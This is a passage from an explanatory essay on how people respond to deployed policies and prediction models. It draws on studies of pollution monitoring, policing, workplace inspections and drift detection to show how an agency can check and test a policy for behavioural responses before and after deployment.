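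Local governments may be responding as well as factories. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou interprets as a sign that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and several Midwestern states. Counties with large gaps tended to have wood-product or mining industries.

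Even a small difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days can change a regulator's decision. Suppose a monitor runs one day in every six, and a town's pollution is 10 units on that day and 11 on the other five. If the legal limit for the average is 10.5, the town passes because the monitor records an average of 10, although the true average is 10.8.

Local governments that run their own air-quality monitors may also respond by switching them off, which changes the recorded data even if pollution stays the same. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when counties issued air-quality alerts. The alerts are based on the governments' own pollution forecasts, so shutdowns that coincide with them suggest that officials skipped monitoring when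 they expected bad air. They developed the test on a monitor in Jersey City, then applied it to more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. This is evidence of a problem in particular places, not of widespread tampering.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper on China, reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs a contract with the outside firm assigned to run its monitoring stations. The assignment of firms was unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics, so a tendency for certain firms to work in cleaner cities would not explain the drop. As the title indicates, the concern is that cities may win over the firms that measure their air. Where that happens, varying the monitoring schedule would not help, because the firm taking the measurements knows the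 schedule.

### Crime that moves to nearby streets

The Rajasthan trial compared checkpoint locations. A larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, tested whether extra policing on the worst streets reduces crime or moves it. The city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, more municipal services, both or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*). Like most criminologists, officials expected nearby streets to benefit too.

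Blattman and colleagues found modest direct effects, even on the streets with the most crime. In most cases, crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. They suggest that a thief with a lasting motive will look for another target, whereas someone who would have got into a fight on a patrolled street may not start one elsewhere.

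The size of the displacement is uncertain. *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), the first version of the study by Blattman and colleagues, reported that the effects on other streets outweighed the direct ones. By 2019, they were describing the direct effects as imprecise. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2–3%, but they found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city.

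Displacement is hard to measure because it can spread thinly over many streets. If extra patrols prevent two thefts on one street but add a quarter of a theft on each of eight nearby streets, the total stays the same. The change on the patrolled street is eight times the change on any other, so it is much easier to detect. Comparing patrolled streets with their neighbours would also double-count the thefts that moved, and a test has to be designed to deal with this form of interference.

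Targeted policing does not always move crime elsewhere, and sometimes it reduces crime in neighbouring areas. In their review of earlier research, Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of foot patrols in Philadelphia that found limited displacement. They also cite work on drug markets in Jersey City and on the Mexican drug war in which crime fell near the targeted areas compared with places further away.

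The Bogotá experiment compared different treatments of high-crime streets. It did not test whether the same patrols would have done more good spread across the city, so the results do not show that the city chose the wrong streets. A forecast based only on crime prevented at the patrolled addresses would still have been too optimistic about total crime, especially theft.

### The case for targeting

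Making every inspection random can keep targets from learning a policy, but it may do little to improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied with emission standards only slightly more often than before.

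Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra visits had little effect because they were poorly targeted. When the regulator could choose, it concentrated heavily on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator and the plants, and calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

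The factor of three comes from a simulation, not a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on the model. It is also an estimate for officials who can change which plants they visit. A plant that becomes dirtier may attract more visits, which gives it a reason to stay clean. Plants left off a fixed list based on old records would not have this incentive.

These results are compatible with those from Rajasthan, where police chiefs chose the three most promising spots for the rotating checkpoints and only the choice among those three was random. Drivers can also switch roads in a few minutes to avoid a checkpoint, but a factory cannot move to avoid an inspector. Together, the two studies support concentrating enforcement on places with serious problems while keeping targets uncertain about exactly where or when the next visit will happen.

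A study of American workplaces provides stronger evidence for using past data. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some of its inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random assignment to estimate that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They then used machine learning to work out which workplaces would have benefited most. By inspecting those, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

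The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, recommends that OSHA adopt such methods. The random assignment is a major strength because it separates the effect of an inspection from the reasons inspectors usually choose a workplace. But the projection applies effects measured under one rule to a different rule. The gain will appear in practice only if inspections do as much good at firms that expect them, and firms that learn they are unlikely to be inspected don't become more careless.

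An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the second assumption. If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, an average workplace would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. Suppose OSHA can inspect one workplace in 20, and better targeting raises the injuries prevented per inspection from 2.4 to 4.8. The extra gain disappears if each of the 19 uninspected workplaces has about 0.13 more injuries under the new rule than under random selection. That is an increase of only about 0.5%, which would be hard to notice at any single firm.

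Firms' response could also increase the gain. A firm that knows OSHA inspects workplaces with many injuries has a reason to prevent injuries before an inspector arrives. It also has a reason to underreport them, which would make the rule look successful while making the data behind it less reliable. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues consider whether the reported injury rates are valid and whether results from the randomly inspected workplaces apply to others. The second check concerns different workplaces under the same programme, so it cannot show how any workplace would behave once OSHA had changed its rule. Measuring that would require a trial of the new rule.

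### What responded, and how much

The static choice was the best single spot in Rajasthan, the cheaper schedule in Chile, and sampling one day in six in the US air-quality network. The last column of the table indicates whether that choice would have been wrong once people responded.

| Study | What responded | How fast | How strongly | Was the static choice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, India | Drivers' choice of road and whether they drove drunk | Catches at fixed sites fell from week to week | Night accidents fell 35% with rotation and 8% with fixed sites | Yes for accidents; unclear for deaths |
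| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, Chile | Where and when sellers offered hake, and whether they hid it | Within a month | Sales fell 19 points with unpredictable visits and 6 with predictable ones | Yes, if the aim was to reduce total sales |
| Zou, United States | Pollution on monitored days | Within each six-day cycle | Air was significantly worse on unmonitored days | Yes, because the records made the air look too clean |
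| Mu and colleagues, United States | When monitors shut down | Around the time of air-quality alerts | Suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas | Yes, where officials switched monitors off to avoid bad readings |
| Blattman and colleagues, Colombia | Where crimes happened, especially property crimes | Within eight months | Total crime fell by no more than about 2–3% | Forecasts that ignored displacement were too optimistic; no test of spreading patrols citywide |
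| Duflo and colleagues, India | Plants' compliance and emissions | During the experiment | Doubling inspections with random visits raised compliance slightly; chosen visits did three times as much in simulations | No, if the alternative was to choose every plant at random |
| Johnson and colleagues, United States | Injuries at inspected workplaces | Over five years | 9% fewer serious injuries after an inspection | Unknown, because the new targeting rule was never in force |

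## Checking a policy before it is deployed

Nobody knows how American firms would behave under the new targeting rule, because OSHA has never used it. An agency in that position can still work out, in four steps, how large the firms' response would have to be to reverse its choice of policy, and whether a response of that size is plausible.

| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. List what could respond | A table of channels, with the likely timing and direction of each |
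| 2. Estimate the response from past decisions | A plausible range for the response strength |
| 3. Calculate the break-even response | The strength at which the static optimum loses its lead |
| 4. Simulate the leading policies | The combinations of strength, delay and horizon at which the ranking flips |

### Step 1: List what could respond

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and describes six kinds of feedback loop, largely following an earlier classification by Pagan and colleagues. The first six rows below apply these to the inspectorate, and the last two add channels that are easy to forget. The timings and directions are guesses that the inspectorate would need to check.

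| Channel | Example | How soon | Helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: a decision changes the person or site | A manager repairs a machine guard after a visit | Weeks | Helps |
| Outcome: a decision changes the result the policy tries to predict | Injuries rise at a factory that gets no visits | Months | Hurts |
| Strategic: people try to get a better decision | Managers hide defects to move down the ranking | Once they work out the ranking | Hurts |
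| Feature: a decision changes a value the policy uses later | A visit adds to a factory's record, which earns it another visit | Next re-ranking | Usually hurts |
| Model: a decision determines which data analysts get | Factories without visits produce no new records | Next re-ranking | Hurts |
| Sampling: decisions change who is in the population | Firms move to a district with fewer inspections | Years | Usually hurts |
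| Interference: a decision about one site affects another | Managers hear about a visit to a neighbour and make repairs | Weeks | Helps |
| Staff: the agency's own people react | Inspectors search less carefully at factories with a low rank | Weeks | Hurts |

How quickly people respond varies widely between settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. They also point out that people usually see a model's outputs but not its inner workings, so the list should record what each group can observe. A factory manager knows how often inspectors come and may hear about visits to neighbours, but probably cannot see the formula behind the ranking.

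Whether a response to a prediction helps or hurts depends on the objective, not on whether the prediction comes true. Fybish and Susnjak give two medical examples. In the first, a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted, arranges extra care and so prevents the readmission. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The first prediction did its patient more good than the second, even though only the second came true.

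Fybish and Susnjak also propose a matrix for deciding how much attention a response deserves. *Strength* is how much deployment changes the data, and *impact* is how serious the consequences of that change are. These are their examples:

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low strength** | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Retail stock forecasts | A trading model that exploits a market loophole once |
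| **Medium strength** | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Risk scores for bail decisions |
| **High strength** | Computer-controlled characters in a game | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

They recommend ordinary monitoring where strength is low and impact is low or medium. Where impact is low but strength is medium or high, they would let algorithms retrain or optimise automatically. They want people to govern every high-impact case, whatever its strength. An inspectorate that tries to prevent serious injuries would probably count as a high-impact case.

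The matrix has no numerical thresholds, and Fybish and Susnjak call the placement of any case subjective. Impact is supposed to cover only the consequences of the response. A hurricane forecast may save many lives, but its impact is negligible because it does not move the hurricane. Yet Fybish and Susnjak rate the impact of retail stock forecasts as medium because a wrong forecast leads to spoiled food or empty shelves, which would happen without any response. The three recommendations, as worded, also do not cover shopping recommendations or surge pricing, although the paper suggests a separate strategy for each.

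A more basic limitation is that an analyst uses the matrix to rate one policy at a time, while the inspectorate has to choose between policies. In the two-site example, a response of 0.3% a week, which most people would call weak, is enough to reverse the choice over a year. An agency can use the matrix to help decide how much scrutiny a policy needs, but not to decide which policy is best.

### Step 2: Estimate the response from past decisions

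The most useful evidence is an earlier change of policy that had nothing to do with conditions at the sites. Suppose a staff shortage left 300 sites similar to B without visits for 26 weeks, while 300 others kept their fortnightly visits. Hospital records show 2% more injuries at the unvisited sites (95% confidence interval: −2% to 6%). If a lack of visits raises a site's injury rate by r a week, the average rate over the 26 weeks is about 12.5r above the starting rate. The best estimate of r is therefore 0.16% a week, with a plausible range from −0.16% to 0.46%.

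Data from a few sites would be almost useless for this purpose. A site that averages 0.9 incidents a week has about 23 in 26 weeks, and chance alone could easily add or remove five. A response of 0.2% a week would add only 0.6.

If the policy never changed, analysts might try to learn from differences between the cases it covered. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this works for a model whose prediction about each person affects that person's outcome. Most models always make the same prediction for the same features, so analysts can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features.

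The same difficulty arises with inspections. Suppose an inspectorate has always made one visit for every two violations in a factory's record, and each factory has 0.8 times as many violations the following year. If x is the number of past violations and a is the number of visits, then a is always 0.5x. All three equations below fit the data perfectly, but they give different predictions for what would happen if the inspectorate doubled its visits.

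| Equation for next year's violations | Forecast for x = 10 with 5 visits | Forecast for x = 10 with 10 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8x (visits have no effect) | 8 | 8 |
| 1.0x − 0.4a | 8 | 6 |
| 1.2x − 0.8a | 8 | 4 |

More records of the same kind would not help, because every factory with ten past violations got five visits. Adding the past decisions to a statistical model may even make it less accurate. In a simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a model that used the old predictions as an input was less accurate under a new policy than one that left them out, because it attributed the whole effect of the features to the predictions.

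They identify three situations in which old data can be enough.

If the old policy sometimes gave similar cases different predictions by chance, analysts can compare their outcomes to check a new policy. This works only if every prediction the new policy makes is one the old policy could have made for the same kind of case. In simulations based on US census data, even a little randomness was enough. The inspectorate's ten-year lottery provided such randomness by giving every factory some chance of a visit and some chance of none.

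Suppose inspectors visit every factory with a risk score of 50 or more. Factories with scores of 49 and 51 are almost alike, but only those with 51 get a visit. The jump in outcomes at the cut-off of 50 is therefore an estimate of the effect of visits, provided everything else changes smoothly there. The estimate applies only to factories near the cut-off, unless visits have the same effect at all factories.

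**A complicated rule and a simple relationship.** Suppose the inspectorate visits a factory with x past violations 0.05x² times, so a factory with 10 past violations gets 5 visits and one with 20 gets 20. The following year, the first factory has 8 violations and the second has 12. If the following year's violations equal bx + ca, where a is the number of visits, only b = 1.0 and c = −0.4 fit both factories. But this works only if violations would have been proportional to the past record without any visits. If that relationship is actually curved, analysts could mistake the curve for an effect of inspections.

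For all three methods, the agency needs a record of what the policy predicted or decided in each case. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that standard research datasets rarely include such records. An inspectorate should therefore keep its old risk scores, cut-offs and lottery draws as well as its inspection reports.

These methods also assume that people respond to the decision about themselves, not to the rule behind it or to decisions about others. Only a past change in the rule could show how managers react to it.

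### Step 3: Calculate the break-even response

If rates stay fixed in the two-site example, "always A" misses 46.8 incidents in 52 weeks and alternation misses 49.4. "Always A" therefore has a lead of 2.6 incidents to lose. Now suppose a visit lowers a site's rate by r a week and neglect raises it by r. For small values of r, the calculation is as follows:

1. Under "always A", B's rate rises by about 0.9r each week. The extra incidents missed are 0.9r × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 51), or about 1,193r.
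2. Under alternation, the inspector has visited A the week before each of her 26 visits to B. This lowers the number of incidents she misses at A by about 26r.
3. The two policies are equal when 1,193r + 26r = 2.6, which gives r = 0.21% a week. Including compound growth hardly changes the result.

A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer. Site A starts with 0.1 more incidents a week than site B. B's rate grows by 0.2% a week, from 0.9 to about 1.0 over the year, so it averages 0.95. Alternation also misses an average of 0.95 incidents a week.

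British officials use the same idea to assess public spending. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines a *switching value* as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. In its worked example, an imaginary project has an initial cost of £2 million and would stop being value for money if that cost rose to £2.582 million. Analysts can find a switching value with algebra or by trying different numbers in a spreadsheet. The inspectorate's calculation differs only in comparing a policy with its rival instead of with a net value of zero.

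The break-even response of 0.21% a week is above the best estimate from step 2 (0.16%) but well inside the plausible range, which extends to 0.46%. If there were no response, "Always A" would miss 2.6 fewer incidents a year than alternation. It would miss 0.6 fewer at the best estimate and 3.5 more at the top of the range.

If neglect makes a site worse but visits don't improve it, the break-even response rises to 0.41% a week, because both sites get worse under alternation too. If the alternative is instead to always send the inspector to the site that is currently worse, it would start to beat "always A" at only 0.10%. But at 0.2%, this would save only about 0.6 incidents a year, which might not justify the extra monitoring needed to know both sites' current rates.

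### Step 4: Simulate the leading policies

The break-even calculation assumed an immediate response and a one-year horizon. A simulation can vary both, and the most useful result to report is the point at which the ranking of the policies changes. In the table below, both sites keep their original rates during the delay and then respond as before. Each figure is the weekly response above which alternation beats "always A".

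| Horizon | No delay | 12-week delay | 26-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0.41% | 1.4% | Never |
| 52 weeks | 0.21% | 0.34% | 0.80% |
| 104 weeks | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.18% |

If the response is 0.16%, the best estimate, alternation does better in two of the nine cases, both over two years. At the top of the plausible range, it does better in six. The choice therefore depends at least as much on how far ahead the inspectorate looks as on the exact size of the response. Results during the transition also matter because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the best policy once people have adjusted may not be the best while they are still adjusting.

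A real policy has many more uncertain features than this example. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that simulates all combinations of design choices and assumptions about the environment. For a bank, it might combine several approval thresholds with several guesses about how much a default damages a borrower's credit score. The ranges come from past data or from people who know the setting. The software repeats each random simulation until the average result is reasonably precise, then ranks the settings by how much they affect long-term fairness. An inspectorate could use the same method to rank settings by their effect on missed incidents. It would also need to vary the number of sites, because the greedy policy Yu and colleagues tested coped with five sites but not ten.

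She and her colleagues argue that the model of the environment need not be exact, because the aim is to find out which factors matter, not to forecast events. The simulation is therefore worth running early, before anyone has reliable estimates. But it can rank only the factors that someone thought to include.

If analysts assume how the environment will respond to a policy, they may not need new data to estimate how the policy would perform under that response. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves this for responses that change the relationship between features and outcomes in proportion to the model's output. In that case, an estimate that combines the existing training data with the assumed response is right on average, but it will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

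*Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a learned model of the response could predict a change in the ranking of three image classifiers. In the simulation, each classifier's accuracy on different kinds of picture affected which pictures it saw next.

| Classifier | Accuracy before deployment | Predicted accuracy after deployment | Actual accuracy after deployment |
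|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.60% | 76.42% | 72.50% |
| 2 | 82.12% | 77.66% | 78.72% |
| 3 | 81.80% | 77.53% | 75.90% |

The classifier that was best on the old data became the worst, and the predictions ranked all three classifiers correctly. But the predicted gap between best and worst was only 1.2 percentage points, while the actual gap was 6.2. Random guessing would also get the order right one time in six. The simulation was also a favourable test, because the response followed a fixed rule that the model could learn over many rounds of deployment. Few agencies have replaced their policies often enough to learn a response this way.

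### Three verdicts

An agency can *deploy* the static optimum if the whole plausible range of responses lies below the break-even response for every horizon and delay that matters. If the range in the two-site example were −0.05% to 0.05% a week, "always A" would still perform best in all nine cases. The agency can also deploy the policy if it might be slightly worse than the alternative, but by less than the cost of switching.

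If the break-even response falls inside the plausible range, the agency should *deploy with a test*, provided it could detect any harm in time to reverse it. This is the right verdict for the two-site example, where the agency would have to measure incidents at B without relying on visits, because the inspector never goes there under "always A".

The agency should *redesign* the policy if most of the plausible range lies above the break-even response. A range of 0.4% to 0.6% a week would make "always A" worse over a year unless the sites took several months to react. Redesign is also the safer verdict if the response could cause serious and irreversible harm before a test could detect it. The impact rating from step 1 matters here because two policies with the same break-even response may need different verdicts if one affects injuries and the other paperwork.

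### How the check can mislead

The most obvious danger is that the simulations omit a channel. Suppose firms that own factories at both sites move dangerous work from A to B to avoid the inspector. If this adds 0.1% a week to B's rate on top of the estimated 0.16%, the total of 0.26% exceeds the break-even response. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because none of them would include this move. Asking factory managers and inspectors how they would get round the new policy is an easy way to look for missing channels.

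A check can also mislead when the people it covers respond differently from the rest of the population. *Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), considers predictions that affect both the sample analysts study and the wider population. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite. For example, under a new ranking, factories that already get regular visits might become safer while those that no longer expect any become more dangerous. An estimate of the ranking's effect on the first group would then have the wrong sign for the second.

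A simulation with too short a horizon makes the static optimum look safer than it is. If the response is delayed by 26 weeks and the simulation covers only 26 weeks, "always A" scores best however strong the response is, because the simulation ends before the response begins. The horizon should be long enough for people to notice the policy and for the effects to build up.

The estimate in step 2 may also come from a much milder policy than the one being considered. In that example, 300 sites had no visits for 26 weeks during a staff shortage, and their managers probably expected the inspectors to return. Under "always A", managers at B would eventually realise that the inspectors were not coming back, and some might stop maintaining their machines.

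Errors also grow quickly as the new policy moves away from the old one. In the simplest model that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider, each unit of change in the prediction changes the outcome by a fixed amount, α. If an analyst ignores this response, the additional mean squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If the analyst accounts for the response but misjudges α, the same formula applies with the error in α in place of α. Tripling the difference between the predictions therefore multiplies the additional error by nine. If people respond abruptly at some threshold, the error may be larger still. Where a simulation covers policy changes larger than any made before, the inspectorate should mark those results as untested and should not use them to justify deploying without a test.

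## Testing for a response after deployment

An agency that tests a policy after deploying it needs to find out whether people are responding to it, and how strongly. Many organisations already run drift alarms, which compare new data with old and alert staff when they differ. These alarms can detect a change in the data but cannot establish whether the policy caused it.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the problem with a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, or a database fault may be replacing missing counts with zeros. The records can look the same in both cases, but only a real loss of interest makes cancellations more likely. The fall could also be a response to the service's own policy, if it offers discounts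 to customers it expects to lose and some listen less to get one.

Drift alarms can also miss a response. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) tested two common alarms on simulated data that contained a response. DDM, which looks for a rise in a model's error rate, missed the response in every simulation because it did not make the model less accurate. ADWIN, which tracks the data themselves, did much better. When the model in use provoked the response, ADWIN detected all but the weakest responses, and did so more often than the researchers' own test. But ADWIN also reacts to drift from outside causes and cannot distinguish it from a response.

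To find out whether the policy caused a change, the agency has to vary the policy deliberately and check whether the data change with it.

### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simple test of whether predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to forecast:

1. For each new case, toss a fair coin to decide whether to predict 0 or 1, ignoring everything known about the case.
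2. Act on the prediction as usual.
3. Record the outcome.
4. Compare the outcome rates in the two groups with a standard test, such as the chi-squared test.

The coin is essential because a bank's high-risk customers would default more often than its low-risk ones even if the label had no effect. When a coin decides, any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the predictions and what the bank did about them.

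Gower-Winter and Krempl designed the test for use before deployment, while analysts are still collecting data. An agency can also run it after deployment on a random subset of its cases.

Their formula for the number of cases in each group is

N = χ² × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²],

where p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions and χ² is the threshold for significance, 3.841 at the 5% level. For rates of 10% and 12%, the bracket in the numerator is 0.44 − 0.0484 = 0.3916 and the denominator is 0.0008. Their ratio is 489.5, so N is about 1,880.

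A sample of 1,880 cases per group is too small to detect this effect reliably, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum for doing so. They assume that the observed rates are exactly 10% and 12% and find the sample size at which the test statistic equals the threshold. In a real experiment, even if the true gap is 2 percentage points, the observed gap will fall short of significance about half the time. The test's *power*, the chance that it detects a real effect of this size, is therefore only about 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes about 3,840 cases per group.

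| Outcome rates | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 340 | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 20,900 | 42,700 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Rare outcomes also require more cases. Detecting a relative rise of a fifth takes about 11 times as many cases when the starting rate is 1% as when it is 10%.

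The inspectorate oversees only 2,000 factories. Suppose it assigns its 400 visits at random for a year, and hospital records show a serious injury at 10% of the unvisited factories. The comparison would have 80% power only if visits cut that rate to about 6%. A fall to 9% would probably go unnoticed.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some of its recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). They did not test the difference between the two effects, so these results do not establish that men and women behave differently.

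The effect in the men's section was tiny, and far fewer than one recommendation in ten led to a click. The test detected the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from that section, and in 9% of samples of 10,000.

The test can also miss a response that differs between groups. If a prediction raises the outcome rate by 2 points for half of the cases and lowers it by 2 points for the other half, the averages are the same and the test detects no response. Slow outcomes are also difficult to test. A lender may have to wait years to learn who defaults, and analysing only the loans that have already ended may give a misleading answer.

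### Alternating predictions in a checkerboard

Randomising predictions shows whether they change outcomes. Predictions may also change which people enter the data. If a lender starts approving people with irregular incomes, for example, more of them may apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed the checkerboard test for this kind of response. It divides cases into bands by a feature such as income. In one period, every case in a band gets the same prediction, and neighbouring bands get opposite ones. In the next period, all the predictions switch. On a chart of income against time, the predictions form a checkerboard.

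Suppose the lender approves every applicant with an above-average income and refuses everyone else for the first 1,000 applications, then does the opposite for the next 1,000. If people who get loans encourage others like them to apply, each group's share of applications should grow while the lender is approving that group and shrink otherwise. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse each time the lender switches.

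In the simulations, each run had 100,000 cases, and a period usually lasted 1,000 cases. The researchers compared the first 100 cases of a period with the last 100 to measure how much more common each kind of case had become. They then tested whether this growth differed between periods when that kind of case received the correct prediction and periods when it received the wrong one.

Longer periods made a response easier to detect because it had more time to build up. The test worked well under most outside drift, but it failed when sudden outside changes happened more often than the predictions switched. The researchers also point out that it could raise a false alarm if a cluster of cases drifted from one band to another within a period.

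When there was no response, the test raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The researchers call this rate low, but 20% is far above the 1% significance level they had set. An agency should therefore repeat the test before acting on a positive result.

The test works poorly once the response has settled, because it looks for changes within each period and everyone who was going to react to the existing policy has already done so. In the simulations, the researchers gave some of the cases to an ordinary classifier instead of the checkerboard. If that classifier guessed at random, it could take up to 75% of the cases before detection fell much. If it used a fixed threshold, which quickly pushed the population towards a stable state, detection was noticeably worse when it took only 25%. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone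 and gradually handing cases over to the model, but it is too late for a lender that has used the same model for ten years to do this.

Nobody has tried the test on a real response. The researchers added artificial responses of varying strength to three real datasets. In two of the datasets, the test detected nearly all the responses except those at the lowest strength. It failed at every strength in the third, a set of credit-card transactions of which 0.172% belonged to the rarer class.

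The checkerboard also requires deliberate mistakes, such as refusing applicants whom the lender expects to repay. Fybish and Susnjak note that this may be infeasible or unethical. Deliberate mistakes would be hard to defend in a hospital.

### When a response reaches everyone

Both tests can fail when treating one person or site affects others, which is called interference. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tries a new fare rule on some of its drivers. Those drivers change how they work, which affects how many passengers are left for the others. Comparing the two groups' revenue will therefore probably give a misleading estimate of the effect of applying the rule to all drivers.

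Interference can make a response look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 10% of factories have a serious injury each year. The inspectorate then announces a new policy and visits a random half of the factories.

| What happens | Injury rate with a visit | Injury rate without a visit | Effect according to the comparison | Actual change across all factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement makes every manager more careful, and visits help a little more | 7% | 8% | Down 1 point | Down 2.5 points |
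| Firms move dangerous work to factories that do not get a visit | 8% | 12% | Down 4 points | None |

In the first case, the comparison misses most of the response because the announcement affected both groups. In the second, it counts injuries that moved as injuries prevented. A larger sample would not correct either error. To avoid them, the inspectorate has to give the whole policy to one group of factories that may affect each other and withhold it from another such group, or switch the policy on and off for all the factories.

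### Randomising whole areas

An inspectorate could introduce its new ranking in randomly chosen districts and keep the old rule in the others. The comparison would then remain valid even if managers within a district influence each other.

This takes many more factories than randomising individual ones, because factories in the same district tend to have similar results. If each district has m factories and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two factories in the same district, the required number rises by a factor of

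1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 factories per district and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Detecting a change from 10% to 12% with 80% power would then take about 7,600 factories in each group instead of 3,840. That means 152 districts with the new policy and 152 without, which is more than most countries have.

The districts must also be large enough to contain the response. In Bogotá, property crime seemed to move from patrolled streets to neighbouring ones, so comparing single streets was not enough. Larger areas contain more of the movement, but there are fewer of them, which makes the estimate less precise.

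An agency can learn more by also varying how intensively it applies the policy. It might visit 10% of factories in some districts and 40% in others, choosing the factories at random. If unvisited factories do better in the 40% districts, the policy has probably influenced them too. Comparing factories within a single district would not reveal that.

### Switching the policy on and off

If the agency has only one city to work with, it can compare periods instead. In a *switchback experiment*, it applies one policy to the whole city for a while, then tosses a coin to decide which policy to apply next.

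The main difficulty is that the previous policy may still affect behaviour after a switch. Suppose each day's policy affects that day and the next two, and the experiment lasts 12 days. Bojinov and colleagues show that the best schedule is then to choose the policy by coin toss on days 1, 5, 7 and 9, and to keep it until the next toss. A day counts only if the same policy was in force that day and on the two days before, so more frequent tosses would leave fewer usable days. Less frequent tosses would leave fewer independent comparisons. The schedule is the best one for the worst case, and it requires no assumption about how outcomes change over time.

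In general, the agency should wait about as long between coin tosses as an effect takes to fade. On a ride-hailing platform, the effect of a temporary price rise typically disappears within an hour or two. If effects last two hours, a two-week experiment allows 166 tosses. If factories took 26 weeks to adjust, even a ten-year experiment would allow only 18.

To test for an effect, Bojinov and colleagues keep the recorded outcomes fixed, draw many other schedules that the coin could have produced, and calculate the difference between the policies under each. If few of these differences are as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But four tosses can produce only 16 schedules, and swapping the two policies throughout any schedule gives a difference of the same size, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six tosses. If factories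 need 26 weeks to adjust, the inspectorate would have to wait four years before a significant result was possible.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate that when effects fade by a constant proportion each period, a standard switchback experiment has to run eight times as long to halve its error, compared with four times as long if effects don't persist. Discarding the data from a suitable stretch after each switch almost restores the faster rate, but this depends on effects fading reasonably quickly. If 98% of an effect carried over from month to month, half of it would remain after almost three years.

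An agency with several districts can collect evidence faster by tossing a separate coin for each district at every switching point, as in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) derives schedules for units that also affect each other. In some cases the best schedule is the same as Bojinov and colleagues' for a single unit, but it is more complicated if effects last a long time or if the researchers care most about a policy's direct effect.

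All these designs assume that people do not react to a policy before it starts. This is reasonable for passengers who cannot know the next hour's fare. But factory managers who knew that the inspectorate kept switching policies might put off buying machine guards until they saw which one lasted, much as the firms in Lucas's example time their investments to a temporary tax credit. The experiment would then measure the response to a temporary policy, which may be quite different from the response to a permanent one.

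### Staggering the start

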